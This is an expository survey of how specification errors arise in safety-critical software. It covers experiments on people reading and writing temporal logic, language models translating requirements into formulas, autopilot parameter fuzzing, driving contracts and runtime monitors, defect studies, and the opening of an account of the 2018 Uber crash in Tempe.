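Teachers often find that students learn more by working with material than by reading it. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether this approach would help people check rules. They recruited 55 people for a new grid game, in which a blue player has 30 steps to reach a target without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten rules, and this time could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

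A control group only gave answers. The other participants had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the rule before answering "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before answering "invalid". Some of them received no feedback on their paths. For the rest, a monitor checked each path and rejected any that broke the rule.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. According to Hurley and colleagues' preprint, the control group averaged 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%, but these differences were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

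The lack of a significant gain does not rule out a benefit from drawing with feedback. Each group had about 15 people after exclusions, and scores varied so much that the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 16 points. Two choices in the analysis may also have hidden a benefit. The researchers removed eight people who had given up, four of them from the control group and only one from the group with feedback. If those people would have scored badly, removing them raised the control group's average most. In the feedback group, anyone who failed three times in a row to draw an acceptable path could guess, and the researchers counted all such guesses, 8 of 160 answers, as wrong.

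The paths people drew help explain why drawing helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were meant to satisfy. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn correct paths than people who rejected it. Someone can draw three winning paths and still miss the losing one that the rule allows. It is also possible to reject an invalid rule for a bad reason, after drawing a losing path that breaks it. One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." A solver does something similar when it searches for a counterexample.

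The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments is not evidence that people improved. The second experiment offered two possible answers instead of three, so random guessing would score 50% instead of 33%. It also used a different game and longer rules (43 to 97 symbols, compared with 17 to 49), and its analysis left out people who gave up. The 2024 experiment found no significant effect of expertise, or of whether a rule was valid. The first result is weak evidence about experts, because only seven participants rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5, but the second makes the bias towards approval less certain.

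### A light that comes on exactly once

In both experiments, participants judged rules that someone else had written. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether people could write rules themselves. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed it.

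They surveyed students on a university logic course over three years. They also surveyed 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. Most questions were about simple objects, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
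|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing was about twice as error-prone as reading. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A typical wrong answer was

◇(red ∧ ○□¬red)

where the circle means "at the next step". Read aloud, it sounds right: "At some moment the red light is on, and from the next step it is never on again." But suppose the light is on at step 1, off at step 2, on at step 3 and off from then on. Step 3 meets the condition, so the formula is true, although the light came on twice. People who write this formula seem to read "at some moment" as "the first time". A correct version is

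◇red ∧ □(red → ○□¬red)

which requires that the light come on, and that *whenever* it is on, it never come on again afterwards. If the light stood for the release of a parcel, the faulty formula would accept a drone that dropped three parcels. Four of the researchers' answers relied on the same assumption, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

A smaller mistake, forgetting the circle in the correct version, has a very different effect. The formula then requires the light to be off at the moment it is on, because "always" includes the present, so no run in which the light comes on can satisfy it. A consistency check would catch this mistake but would pass the formula that allows three parcels.

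The most common error in writing specifications was leaving out "always". Without that operator, written as a box, "if the battery is low, the drone is descending" applies only to the first moment of the flight. People also commonly misunderstood "until", which in its standard definition requires the second condition to become true eventually. About half the 2021 students overlooked this. Under that definition, a flight that never reaches 200 metres violates the rule "no dangerous command until the altitude is at least 200 metres", even if nobody gives a dangerous command. Others believed that the first condition has to stop being true when the second becomes true, which the definition does not require.

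Siu and colleagues re-examined the part of this data in which people judged whether a run satisfied a formula. Participants did well overall, but found it harder to recognise a run that broke the formula than one that satisfied it. This is some evidence for the bias towards approval from a separate group of people, most of them trained.

### Would engineers do better?

Unlike the participants in these experiments, engineers who review a specification know the system, can spend days on the review, and can consult colleagues or run a simulation. Most of the people in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments were new to formal logic, and they earned between 67 cents and two dollars for each correct answer. The researchers who took part in Greenman and colleagues' study were more like the people who write real specifications, but they were unpaid and answered abstract questions without a solver.

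In other ways the experiments were easier than real work. The map was small, the opponents stood still and "winning" had an exact definition. A reviewer of a driving specification must judge whether a rule captures something like "take care near cyclists", which nobody has fully defined. Real specifications also contain many more formulas. An engineer who has seen mostly correct specifications may be even more inclined to approve the next one than people who had no idea what to expect.

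Earlier research on Z, another formal notation, suggests that a course in logic isn't enough to ensure correct reasoning. Siu and colleagues cite experiments in which trained computer scientists used everyday shortcuts instead of logical reasoning, especially when the symbols referred to familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

So the percentages are poor estimates of how often an engineering review fails. It seems safer to conclude that reading a formula and feeling sure of it is weak evidence that it is correct, even for someone with training. This fits the case of the DLR monitors, whose authors also considered them correct. None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing a real vehicle's specification with their usual tools. A study that did would be far more informative than another experiment with a grid game.

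### Letting a tool choose the examples

Both Lincoln Laboratory papers suggest showing reviewers examples of what a rule permits. A tool called STL Debugger already does this. The user types a formula, and the tool generates a run that satisfies it. If the formula should have excluded that run, the formula is wrong. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, used the tool while writing formulas for dangerous motorway situations, such as a car cutting in too closely.

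The researchers' first definition of "danger" was too loose. The tool soon produced a run in which two cars counted as in danger even though they were too far apart to affect each other. They eventually replaced the definition with one based on the safe following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They also used the tool to compare versions of a formula by asking for a run that satisfied the old version but not the new one.

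A run that satisfies a formula can show only that the formula permits too much, so the user has to ask for a run that violates it to find out whether it forbids too much. The examples also include only the quantities in the formula. For a rule about height above the take-off point, the tool would plot only that height, and the user would not see the valley floor.

Reimann and colleagues found the tool helpful even for people with a background in logic, but they relied on their own experience and did not report a test on users. The nearest evidence is the 2024 experiment, in which participants made up their own examples. A tool might produce better examples, because people tend to draw the paths they already have in mind. Hurley and colleagues propose generating runs that only just satisfy a rule, since these are likely to be awkward cases, but they did not test the idea.

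### SpecVerify and the Lockheed Martin requirements

If writing formulas is harder for people than reading them, a language model could write the first draft. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecVerify, a system that does this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, turns each English requirement into a more precise statement and then into assertions in the programming language C. A model checker checks the code against these assertions. The researchers used 58 requirements from nine of the ten Lockheed Martin problems to which NASA had applied FRET.

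The researchers compared the results by hand with the properties that people had written earlier and found them logically equivalent for 46 of the 58 requirements (79%). The paper's figure of 46.5% is the share of requirements for which verification was completed, and the model checker's limits explain most of the rest.

Not all of the other 12 were the model's mistakes. In about four cases the earlier team had apparently written no property to compare with, because their logic could not express the requirement. In two cases the model left out an assumption that people had added. One of these, that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero, was missing because the requirements document doesn't mention it. In another case the model followed the document's partly wrong description of a voting system for three sensors.

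Agreement with people also doesn't guarantee correctness. Wang and colleagues found that the earlier team had connected a constant 0 where its logic should have added 1, so its check ignored every input above 50. SpecVerify did not repeat that mistake.

There are two reasons to treat the 79% with caution. The model received the C code along with the requirement, so it could have based an assertion on what the code does instead of on the requirement. Its training data may also have included parts of the work that NASA's researchers published on these problems in 2020. A version of SpecVerify that used an OpenAI model did much worse, producing usable assertions for 35 of the 58 requirements.

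### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six newer models on 15 software requirements taken from real documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, producing 450 formulas, which the researchers judged by hand. They found only two syntax errors. The share of formulas with the correct meaning ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Gemini 3 Pro at 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%.

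One short requirement defeated most of the models. It allowed an operator to override an automatic mode except under two special conditions. GPT-5 mini wrote, in effect,

□((automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → ○override_permitted)

The formula "Whenever the automatic mode is selected and neither condition holds, the override is permitted at the next step" covers the cases in which the override is allowed but not those in which it is forbidden. A system that always permitted the override would satisfy the formula, and a monitor built from it would never report a violation. Only 5 of the 30 attempts at this requirement were correct, and four of the six models failed all five times.

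Newcomb and Ochoa had rated this requirement as medium difficulty. They rated another, which joined several conditions with "until", as hard, but every model translated it correctly every time. The models did well when the sentence already had the structure of a formula and badly when it expressed a permission or an exception. Most of the models made similar mistakes on the same sentence, so having a second model check the first one's work may provide less protection than it appears to. Consistency did not indicate accuracy either, since GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least likely to produce the same formula twice, partly because it wrote the same rule in different correct ways.

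Other tests show a much wider gap between correct syntax and correct meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one failure, the formula required an output to change the instant the system entered a mode, although the requirement did not. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a purpose-built translator whose formulas were syntactically valid 94% of the time and had the right meaning 28% of the time. Older general-purpose models scored between 7% and 15% for meaning on the same test.

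| Test | Model | Usable syntax | Correct meaning | Standard for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 58 requirements | 79% | Researchers' comparison with earlier properties |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2 | 2 errors in 450 formulas, all models | 83% | Researchers' own judgement |
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | GPT-4o | Not given | 44% | Reference formulas |
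| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Purpose-built | 94% | 28% | Equivalence to a reference formula |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o with five examples | 78% | 15% | Equivalence to a reference formula |

The *NeuroNL2LTL* figures also show that automatic sanity checks miss many formulas with the wrong meaning. About 86% of the translator's formulas were valid, satisfiable, and not trivially true, but at most a third of those could have had the right meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

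### Who decides that a translation is correct

The difference between 28% and 83% comes partly from the models and partly from how the researchers scored them. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that captured a reasonable reading of the sentence. This is fair to the model, since English is ambiguous, but it relies on the researchers' judgement. The experiments on people show that trained readers also misread formulas. Comparing each formula with a single reference by computer removes that risk but counts a reasonable alternative reading as an error.

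The reference sets also have faults. *LTLGuard* (2026) points out that one widely used test includes the sentence "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". No translator could be expected to get that right. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2026) argues that earlier tests may have misrepresented what language models can do. Using a new method, it found that current chat models are good at translating into first-order logic. However, first-order logic has no built-in operators for time, and many of the errors involve time.

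Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, used a model checker to compare formulas, and took some of their sentences from Greenman and colleagues' study. They too found that models handled syntax better than meaning. Detailed instructions helped, and asking for the formula as Python code helped substantially. On 56 security requirements, the most common error was applying a temporal operator to the wrong part of the sentence. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found, across 1,475 formulas, that deeply nested temporal operators made failure more likely, while the length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect.

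The best models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested had error rates in the same range as the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study, who got 28% of their formulas wrong, although the questions were too different for a direct comparison. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested, so error rates are probably lower now. A language model is therefore a reasonable way to produce a draft, as long as somebody can check it.

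Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that a non-expert could do the checking. They had each model explain its formula in English, and they propose adding a timeline that shows when each condition applies. These aids may help people who cannot read the symbols, but the researchers did not test them on users, and English text made no significant difference in the capture-the-flag experiment. If the model that misread the requirement also writes the explanation, it may describe its own interpretation of the requirement rather than the formula's actual meaning.

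### Driving rules and drone missions

None of these error rates comes from traffic rules or drone missions, although researchers have applied language models to both. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements from traffic law. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft specifications, then generates dangerous test situations from them. For drones, *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) translates plain-language instructions into signal temporal logic and includes a step that repairs the specification.

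Traffic law may be harder than average for a language model because it consists largely of permissions, exceptions and duties that depend on who is involved, such as the duty to give way. Newcomb and Ochoa's two worst results were for requirements of this kind. One was the override rule, and the other was a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many of the formulas for the second rule covered the speaker but not the listeners. A drone mission such as "fly to the mast, then to the bridge, and keep away from the school" should be easier, because the sentence already states the order of events.

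A formula can have the right structure and still refer to the wrong quantity. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) criticises some earlier tests for leaving out what the symbols stand for. A model can get full marks for translating "go to the green room and then go to the blue room" without connecting G and B to actual rooms. A model that has to write a rule about height above the ground, but whose list of signals includes only height above take-off, could easily repeat the height limiter's error in a formula that looks right.

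## Specification faults in software tests and defect records

A test can expose a wrong specification only if the tester has a second standard to compare it with. For drone autopilots, a convenient standard is that the aircraft should stay stable and follow its route, whatever the manual says about a setting. Several research groups have used it to check the documented limits of autopilot settings in thousands of simulated flights.

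### Safe ranges that contain unsafe values

ArduPilot and PX4, two popular open-source autopilots, have hundreds of adjustable settings, such as the aircraft's maximum tilt. The documentation gives a range for each, and operators can change many of them by radio during flight. *RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of bug involving these ranges. In a range implementation bug, the documented range is right but the code accepts values outside it. In a range specification bug, the documented range includes values that make the aircraft unstable, so code that enforces the range correctly still accepts them.

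RVFuzzer runs the autopilot in a simulator and changes its settings while it flies a course with sharp turns. A detector compares the controller's target state with the aircraft's actual state. RVFuzzer reports a bug if the average difference over a short period exceeds a threshold, or if the controller stops aiming for the mission's targets. To save time, it finds the edge of the safe range by repeatedly halving the interval, on the assumption that once a value is too high, every higher value is at least as bad.

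RVFuzzer found 89 bugs in eight days. Of these, 63 were in the code's range checks and 26 were in the documented ranges, 20 of them in PX4. One PX4 setting has a documented range of 0 to 1, but the simulated aircraft was unstable at values of 0.1 and above.

Some ranges are wrong only in combination with other settings or in bad weather. PX4 allows a maximum pitch rate (the speed at which the nose tips up or down) of up to 1,800. Only 0.4% of that range was unsafe with the other settings at their defaults, but when two related settings were high, everything above about 220 was unsafe, or 88% of the range. ArduPilot's limit on tilt had no unsafe values in calm air, but 13% of its range was unsafe in strong wind, because a low limit prevents the aircraft from tilting far enough to hold its course against gusts.

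When the paper appeared, the autopilots' developers had confirmed 8 of the 87 previously unknown bugs. Kim and colleagues explain that confirming such bugs is slow because it requires testing on many kinds of aircraft and in many conditions. Still, most of the 26 specification bugs probably depend on the researchers' own threshold for instability.

### Why separate ranges cannot be right

A condition from control theory shows why this kind of error is so hard to avoid. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, apply it to a standard controller with three settings. P sets how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, I to the error accumulated so far, and D to how fast the error is changing. For an idealised aircraft with no damping, the controller is stable if all three are positive and

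P × D > I

Suppose a manual allows values from 1 to 5 for P and D and from 1 to 6 for I, with defaults of 3, 3 and 2.

| P | D | I | P × D | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |

An engineer who varies one setting at a time finds no problem in any of the three ranges, but lowering P and D together makes the aircraft unstable. Raising the minimum for P and D to 2 and keeping I below 4 would remove every unstable combination, but it would also forbid some stable ones, such as 1, 5 and 2. Three independent ranges can't express a condition that links the three settings, so any choice of limits will either permit some unstable combinations or forbid some stable ones.

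Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, searched for unsafe combinations of 20 ArduPilot settings. Simulating every combination would have taken too long, so they trained a neural network on flight logs to predict how far each one would push the aircraft from its expected state. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most promising combinations, used these predictions to guide the search. It flagged 2,319 combinations, and simulated flights confirmed that 2,036 were unsafe, although every value was inside its recommended range. In 968 cases the motors were at risk of running out of power to correct the flight, in 500 the drone left its course, and in two it crashed. The researchers also confirmed 106 unsafe combinations on real drones. In one test the drone flew away from its route, and switching it to landing mode did not bring it back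 under control.

The 2,036 combinations are not separate faults, since one badly chosen limit could account for hundreds of them. ArduPilot rejects 564 of them before take-off but accepts them in flight. It already has a suitable check for these, and either the code fails to apply it in the air or nobody specified that it should. The other 1,472 are more clearly due to the documented ranges.

Han and colleagues offer users a choice of narrower ranges. One example includes 28 of the combinations they simulated, of which one was unsafe. A looser example includes 236, of which 133 were unsafe. These proportions overstate the risk of choosing a combination at random, because the search picked out combinations that were likely to fail.

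They also found that RVFuzzer's assumption is sometimes false. For one setting, −2.5 was safe but some values between −1 and 0 were not, so a search that halves the interval at −2.5 never tests those unsafe values.

### Rules taken from the manual

*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021), from another group at Purdue University, looked for faults that may not make an aircraft unstable. The group wrote 56 rules in temporal logic for ArduPilot, PX4 and a third autopilot, Paparazzi. Two of the researchers took about 13 hours to extract the rules from manuals and code comments. The tool changes settings, commands and surroundings in a simulator. After each change, it calculates how close the aircraft is to breaking a rule, and it favours changes that bring the aircraft closer.

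According to ArduPilot's documentation, a drone may release its parachute only if its motors are armed, it is not in a flip or acrobatic mode, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum altitude. PGFuzz found that when the pilot releases the parachute manually, the code checks only the altitude. In simulation, a drone crashed after releasing its parachute during a flip. This is an implementation error, because the documented rule is sensible and the code does not follow it.

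The formula for this rule may be slightly wrong. It requires the drone to be above the minimum altitude whenever the parachute is "on". If "on" means the parachute is out, a drone that releases it correctly will break the rule on its way down. The rule should apply only at the moment of release. FRET makes the same distinction between "whenever" and "upon". The crash during the flip is a real fault under either reading.

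PGFuzz found 156 bugs:

| Autopilot | Documented range too broad | Range not checked by the code | Feature works wrongly | Feature missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | 4 | 82 | 17 | 0 | 103 |
| PX4 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Paparazzi | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All | 41 | 84 | 23 | 8 | 156 |

Only the 41 bugs in the first column are clearly specification errors. They make up 26% of the total, close to RVFuzzer's 29%, but the share ranges from 4% for ArduPilot to 100% for Paparazzi. The share seems to depend heavily on which project the researchers tested and which rules they wrote. Paparazzi's developers had acknowledged none of its 17 bugs when the paper appeared.

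PGFuzz can find an overly broad parameter range because the range conflicts with another rule in the same manual. ArduPilot's documentation allows a maximum roll rate from 0 to 1,080. It also states that in altitude-hold mode, with the throttle stick centred, the drone will keep its height. With this limit and a related setting both low, a simulated drone flew normally until it performed a flip. It then could not roll back quickly enough, lost height and crashed. The flip is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, and test flights without a flip would not have revealed the error. ArduPilot's developers confirmed the bug and proposed new ranges.

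The 84 unchecked ranges are harder to classify. ArduPilot's developers acknowledged 71 of them but declined to add checks, because they consider users responsible for choosing valid values and because the checks would use scarce memory. The missing checks are implementation errors if a documented range is a requirement on the software. If the range is advice to the user, the software has no error, and safety depends on the user reading the manual, much as the European height rules depend on an attentive pilot.

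### Faster searches since 2024

Later tools have mostly tried to find more bad settings in less time. Han, Ma and colleagues (2024) extended their search to other autopilot programs in *Range specification bug detection in flight control systems through fuzzing*, and over 94% of the combinations of settings they reported proved unstable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues object that methods that rely on machine learning for speed often generalise poorly.

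For ArduPilot, the documented ranges of P, I and D contain about 6 million combinations at a reasonable step size, and testing them all at 100 seconds per simulated flight would take 19 years. RouthSearch instead uses theory to calculate where the boundary between stable and unstable settings should lie, then tests combinations near it to find the actual boundary. It fixes P and follows the boundary through the possible values of I and D, then moves to the next P. This works only if the safe settings form one connected region, which the researchers observed but did not prove.

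In 48 hours, RouthSearch found an average of 3,853 unsafe combinations, compared with 449 for PGFuzz, although PGFuzz was built to look for many other kinds of fault. The boundaries RouthSearch found were 92% accurate. They differed between flight modes, so the single range that the manuals give for all modes is another simplification.

*ConTest*, which uses a different stability theory, reports 253 bugs in how ArduPilot and PX4 handle settings. Of these, 58 were new, and the developers acknowledged 54. A post on PX4's forum, *Safety Concerns about Lacking Complete Configuration Validataion in Program*, lists further combinations of settings that crashed a simulated copter even though every value was within its documented range.

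All of these tools depend on someone's definition of bad flying. They would not flag the take-off height limit as a fault, because a drone that flies too high over a valley can still be stable and on course.

### A driving model whose crash definition was wrong

A stable ride is not a sufficient standard for cars, so researchers have to write down what safe driving means, and they make mistakes when they do. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024) tested InterFuser, an AI driving program, on a simulated motorway. They wrote contracts for the car's perception, its control software and its surroundings, each listing what that part assumes and guarantees. Using a model checker, they proved that the car never runs into a vehicle ahead if every part meets its contract.

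The researchers then ran 288 drives in the CARLA simulator and monitored the contracts. A contract was too weak if the proof failed and too strong if an acceptable drive broke it. They alternated between proof and simulation until they were satisfied with the wording. One revision represented cars in the proof as boxes instead of single points, because a car whose centre is in the next lane can still have a corner in the way.

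InterFuser crashed in 62 drives. In three of these, the car had kept all its contracts, which should have been impossible according to the proof. The definition of a crash was at fault. The proof covered only crashes in which the car runs into a vehicle in front. In the three drives, another vehicle hit the car from behind while changing lanes and dragged it forward, and the simulator counted this as a frontal crash. The error showed up only because the results of the proof and the simulation contradicted each other.

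Another revision is more doubtful. The car must brake if the vehicle ahead is no farther away than its braking distance plus one metre. The model moves in steps of one second and assumes braking at 4.6 m/s². At 10 m/s the car needs 10.9 metres to stop, so it only has to brake for a stationary vehicle within 11.9 metres. If the vehicle is 12 metres away, the car can continue at the same speed, and one second later it is 2 metres away and can't stop in time. The model checker found a case of this kind, and the researchers added a contract under which the surroundings guarantee that it never happens. This resembles the braking model in which the obstacle had to move out of the car's way. A margin equal to the distance the car covers in one step would have made the car responsible for preventing such cases.

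The added contract failed in 146 of the 288 drives. Goyal and colleagues attributed the failures to other cars cutting in too closely, and kept the contract. They also checked the moments just before each crash, found that the surroundings had broken no contract, and concluded that their assumptions were correct. But the added contract was vacuously true at every moment they checked, because it applies only when the car is not in danger, and they checked only moments when it already was.

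The definition of danger also closely matches InterFuser's limits. InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres, so the researchers count a vehicle as "ahead" only within that distance. With the assumed braking, a car travelling faster than about 49 km/h needs more than 20 metres to stop. On a motorway, the contract may therefore not require braking for a stationary vehicle until it is too late to avoid a collision. This tests the control software fairly on the information it receives, but no contract will fail because the detection range is too short. The definition may also help explain why the researchers judged only one of the 62 crashes avoidable.

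### The failures that FAME's rule missed

A high detection rate can also depend on how testers define a failure. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework for generating monitors that check an AI component while it runs. Yang and Wang tested it on a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images from CARLA. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

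In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without any warning of its own. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 99%.

In the two failures the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects "classified as a pedestrian", so it did not cover these cases. The monitor worked as specified, and Yang and Wang rightly call this a specification gap. They propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue, though that rule would still miss a pedestrian classified as a lamp post. A simulator can check the new rule, but a car on the road cannot, because it has no independent means of identifying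 real pedestrians.

The researchers defined the failures too, and their account is inconsistent. They say they counted a failure whenever the network's output broke the rule. If so, the monitor, which checks the same rule, should have caught all 31. Perhaps they counted failures using the simulator's record of where the pedestrians were, while the monitor had only the network's output. Either way, the 93.5% does not measure how many dangerous perception errors FAME would catch. Missing a cyclist, or a pedestrian 35 metres away, would not count as a failure because the rule covers neither. One of the failures FAME did catch was a three-frame drop in confidence during which the network never lost the pedestrian.

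### How common are specification errors?

The autopilot tools cannot be used to answer this question, because they find only the faults they are designed to find. Defect records from real projects include a wider range of faults, but their counts cover different things.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, examined 387 software errors found during late testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Those that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed or because the developers had misunderstood how the software would interact with the rest of the spacecraft. This is good evidence that specification errors matter for safety, but earlier tests had presumably removed many simple coding errors, so a count made early in programming would include many more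 of them.

*Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) classified 588 requirement defects recorded over four and a half years of an automotive project at Bosch. Of these, 61% were incorrect or incomplete requirements. The study left out errors in the code, so it does not show what share of the project's defects were requirement defects.

The studies of open-source vehicles start from ordinary bug records. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) sorts 499 bugs in the driving systems Apollo and Autoware by cause. Its 13 causes include incorrect algorithms, incorrect configuration and invalid documentation, but not a wrong requirement. *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot and identifies 168 as specific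 to drones. It also classifies bugs mainly by what was wrong in the software. Neither study provides a basis for estimating the share of specification errors, since a bug caused by a wrong requirement would be classified under another heading.

### Why bug trackers miss them

Someone who reports a bug has to say what the software should have done, and the specification usually settles that. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes testing as finding where a program does not meet its specification. By that definition, a program that follows a wrong specification has no bug. If somebody complains anyway, the developers can close the report as intended behaviour or treat it as a feature request. The ArduPilot user who wanted the altitude fence to follow the terrain made a feature request, although the fence did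 not do what that user needed.

Many open-source projects also have few written requirements. If no document defines what a lane change must achieve, developers have no written requirement to correct, so they change only the code and the defect is recorded as a faulty algorithm.

Repairs for specification errors and implementation errors often look the same. RVFuzzer found that a delivery drone ordered to slow to 0.2 m/s would ignore every later command to speed up. The documented minimum was 0.2 m/s, but the code used a minimum of 1 m/s and compared it with the drone's current speed instead of the requested speed. Developers fixed the comparison and changed the minimum in the code to match the documentation, so this was an implementation error. If 1 m/s had been the right minimum, they would have changed the documentation instead. In either case the record would show one number replaced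 by another, and a researcher reading it later would need to know the reason for the change to tell which kind of error it was.

Some specification errors may never reach a tracker because they have no visible effect until the triggering condition occurs, whereas a coding error that crashes the program on a developer's machine gets reported the same day. For all these reasons, trackers probably under-record specification errors, but nobody can tell by how much from the trackers alone.

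### Leveson's claim about accidents

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has long argued that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not coding errors. Her claim is compatible with the autopilot results, in which about three quarters of the faults were in the code, because she is describing accidents and most faults never cause one.

Testing can increase the share of remaining errors that come from the specification. Consider a hypothetical project that starts with 900 coding errors and 100 specification errors. Tests against the specification remove 99% of the coding errors, while reviews and test flights remove half of the specification errors. That leaves 9 coding errors and 50 specification errors, so the share of specification errors rises from 10% to 85%. This shows how Leveson could be right about accidents even if specification errors are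 a small minority of all defects. Lutz's results are consistent with this, since the dangerous errors that survived until late testing came mostly from requirements and misunderstandings.

However, none of these counts confirms the "virtually all" claim. The spacecraft errors were found in tests and did not cause accidents, and the Bosch study includes no coding errors for comparison. The autopilot studies also found coding errors that could plausibly cause an accident, such as the missing parachute checks.

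The claim is also hard to test because almost any coding error can be described as a missing requirement. If ArduPilot crashes after accepting a value outside its documented range, one investigator could blame the code for not checking the value, while another could blame the requirements for omitting the check. A fair test would have to set the classification rules before examining the accidents, and classify a failure as a coding error whenever following the written requirements would have prevented the accident.

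## Crashes and recalls in which the specification was at fault

A crash or recall has a specification cause if code that met all its written requirements would still have failed. Companies rarely publish those requirements, so anyone applying this test has to rely on what investigators and the companies report about the design. After any crash, somebody can also write a requirement that would have prevented it and call the lack of it the cause. A stricter test therefore requires evidence that the software followed a particular rule, or that the repair changed one.

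Perception errors don't fit the test neatly. A neural network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a bicycle has neither broken a written rule nor followed a wrong one. ISO 21448 would treat the mistake as a limit of the technology. However, designers know that such mistakes happen, and their decision about what the car does when one occurs is part of the specification.

Much of the evidence comes from recall reports that manufacturers write and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Each report describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy.

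### How Uber's software treated a woman crossing the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, described the software's rules in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

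The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following that lane. Three of the rules for prediction mattered in Tempe:

1. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.
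2. When an object's class changed, the software ignored all its earlier positions.
3. An object classed as "other" had no goal either. The software treated it as stationary, and as harmless unless it was directly in the car's path.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, roughly 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
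|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
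| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back emergency braking |
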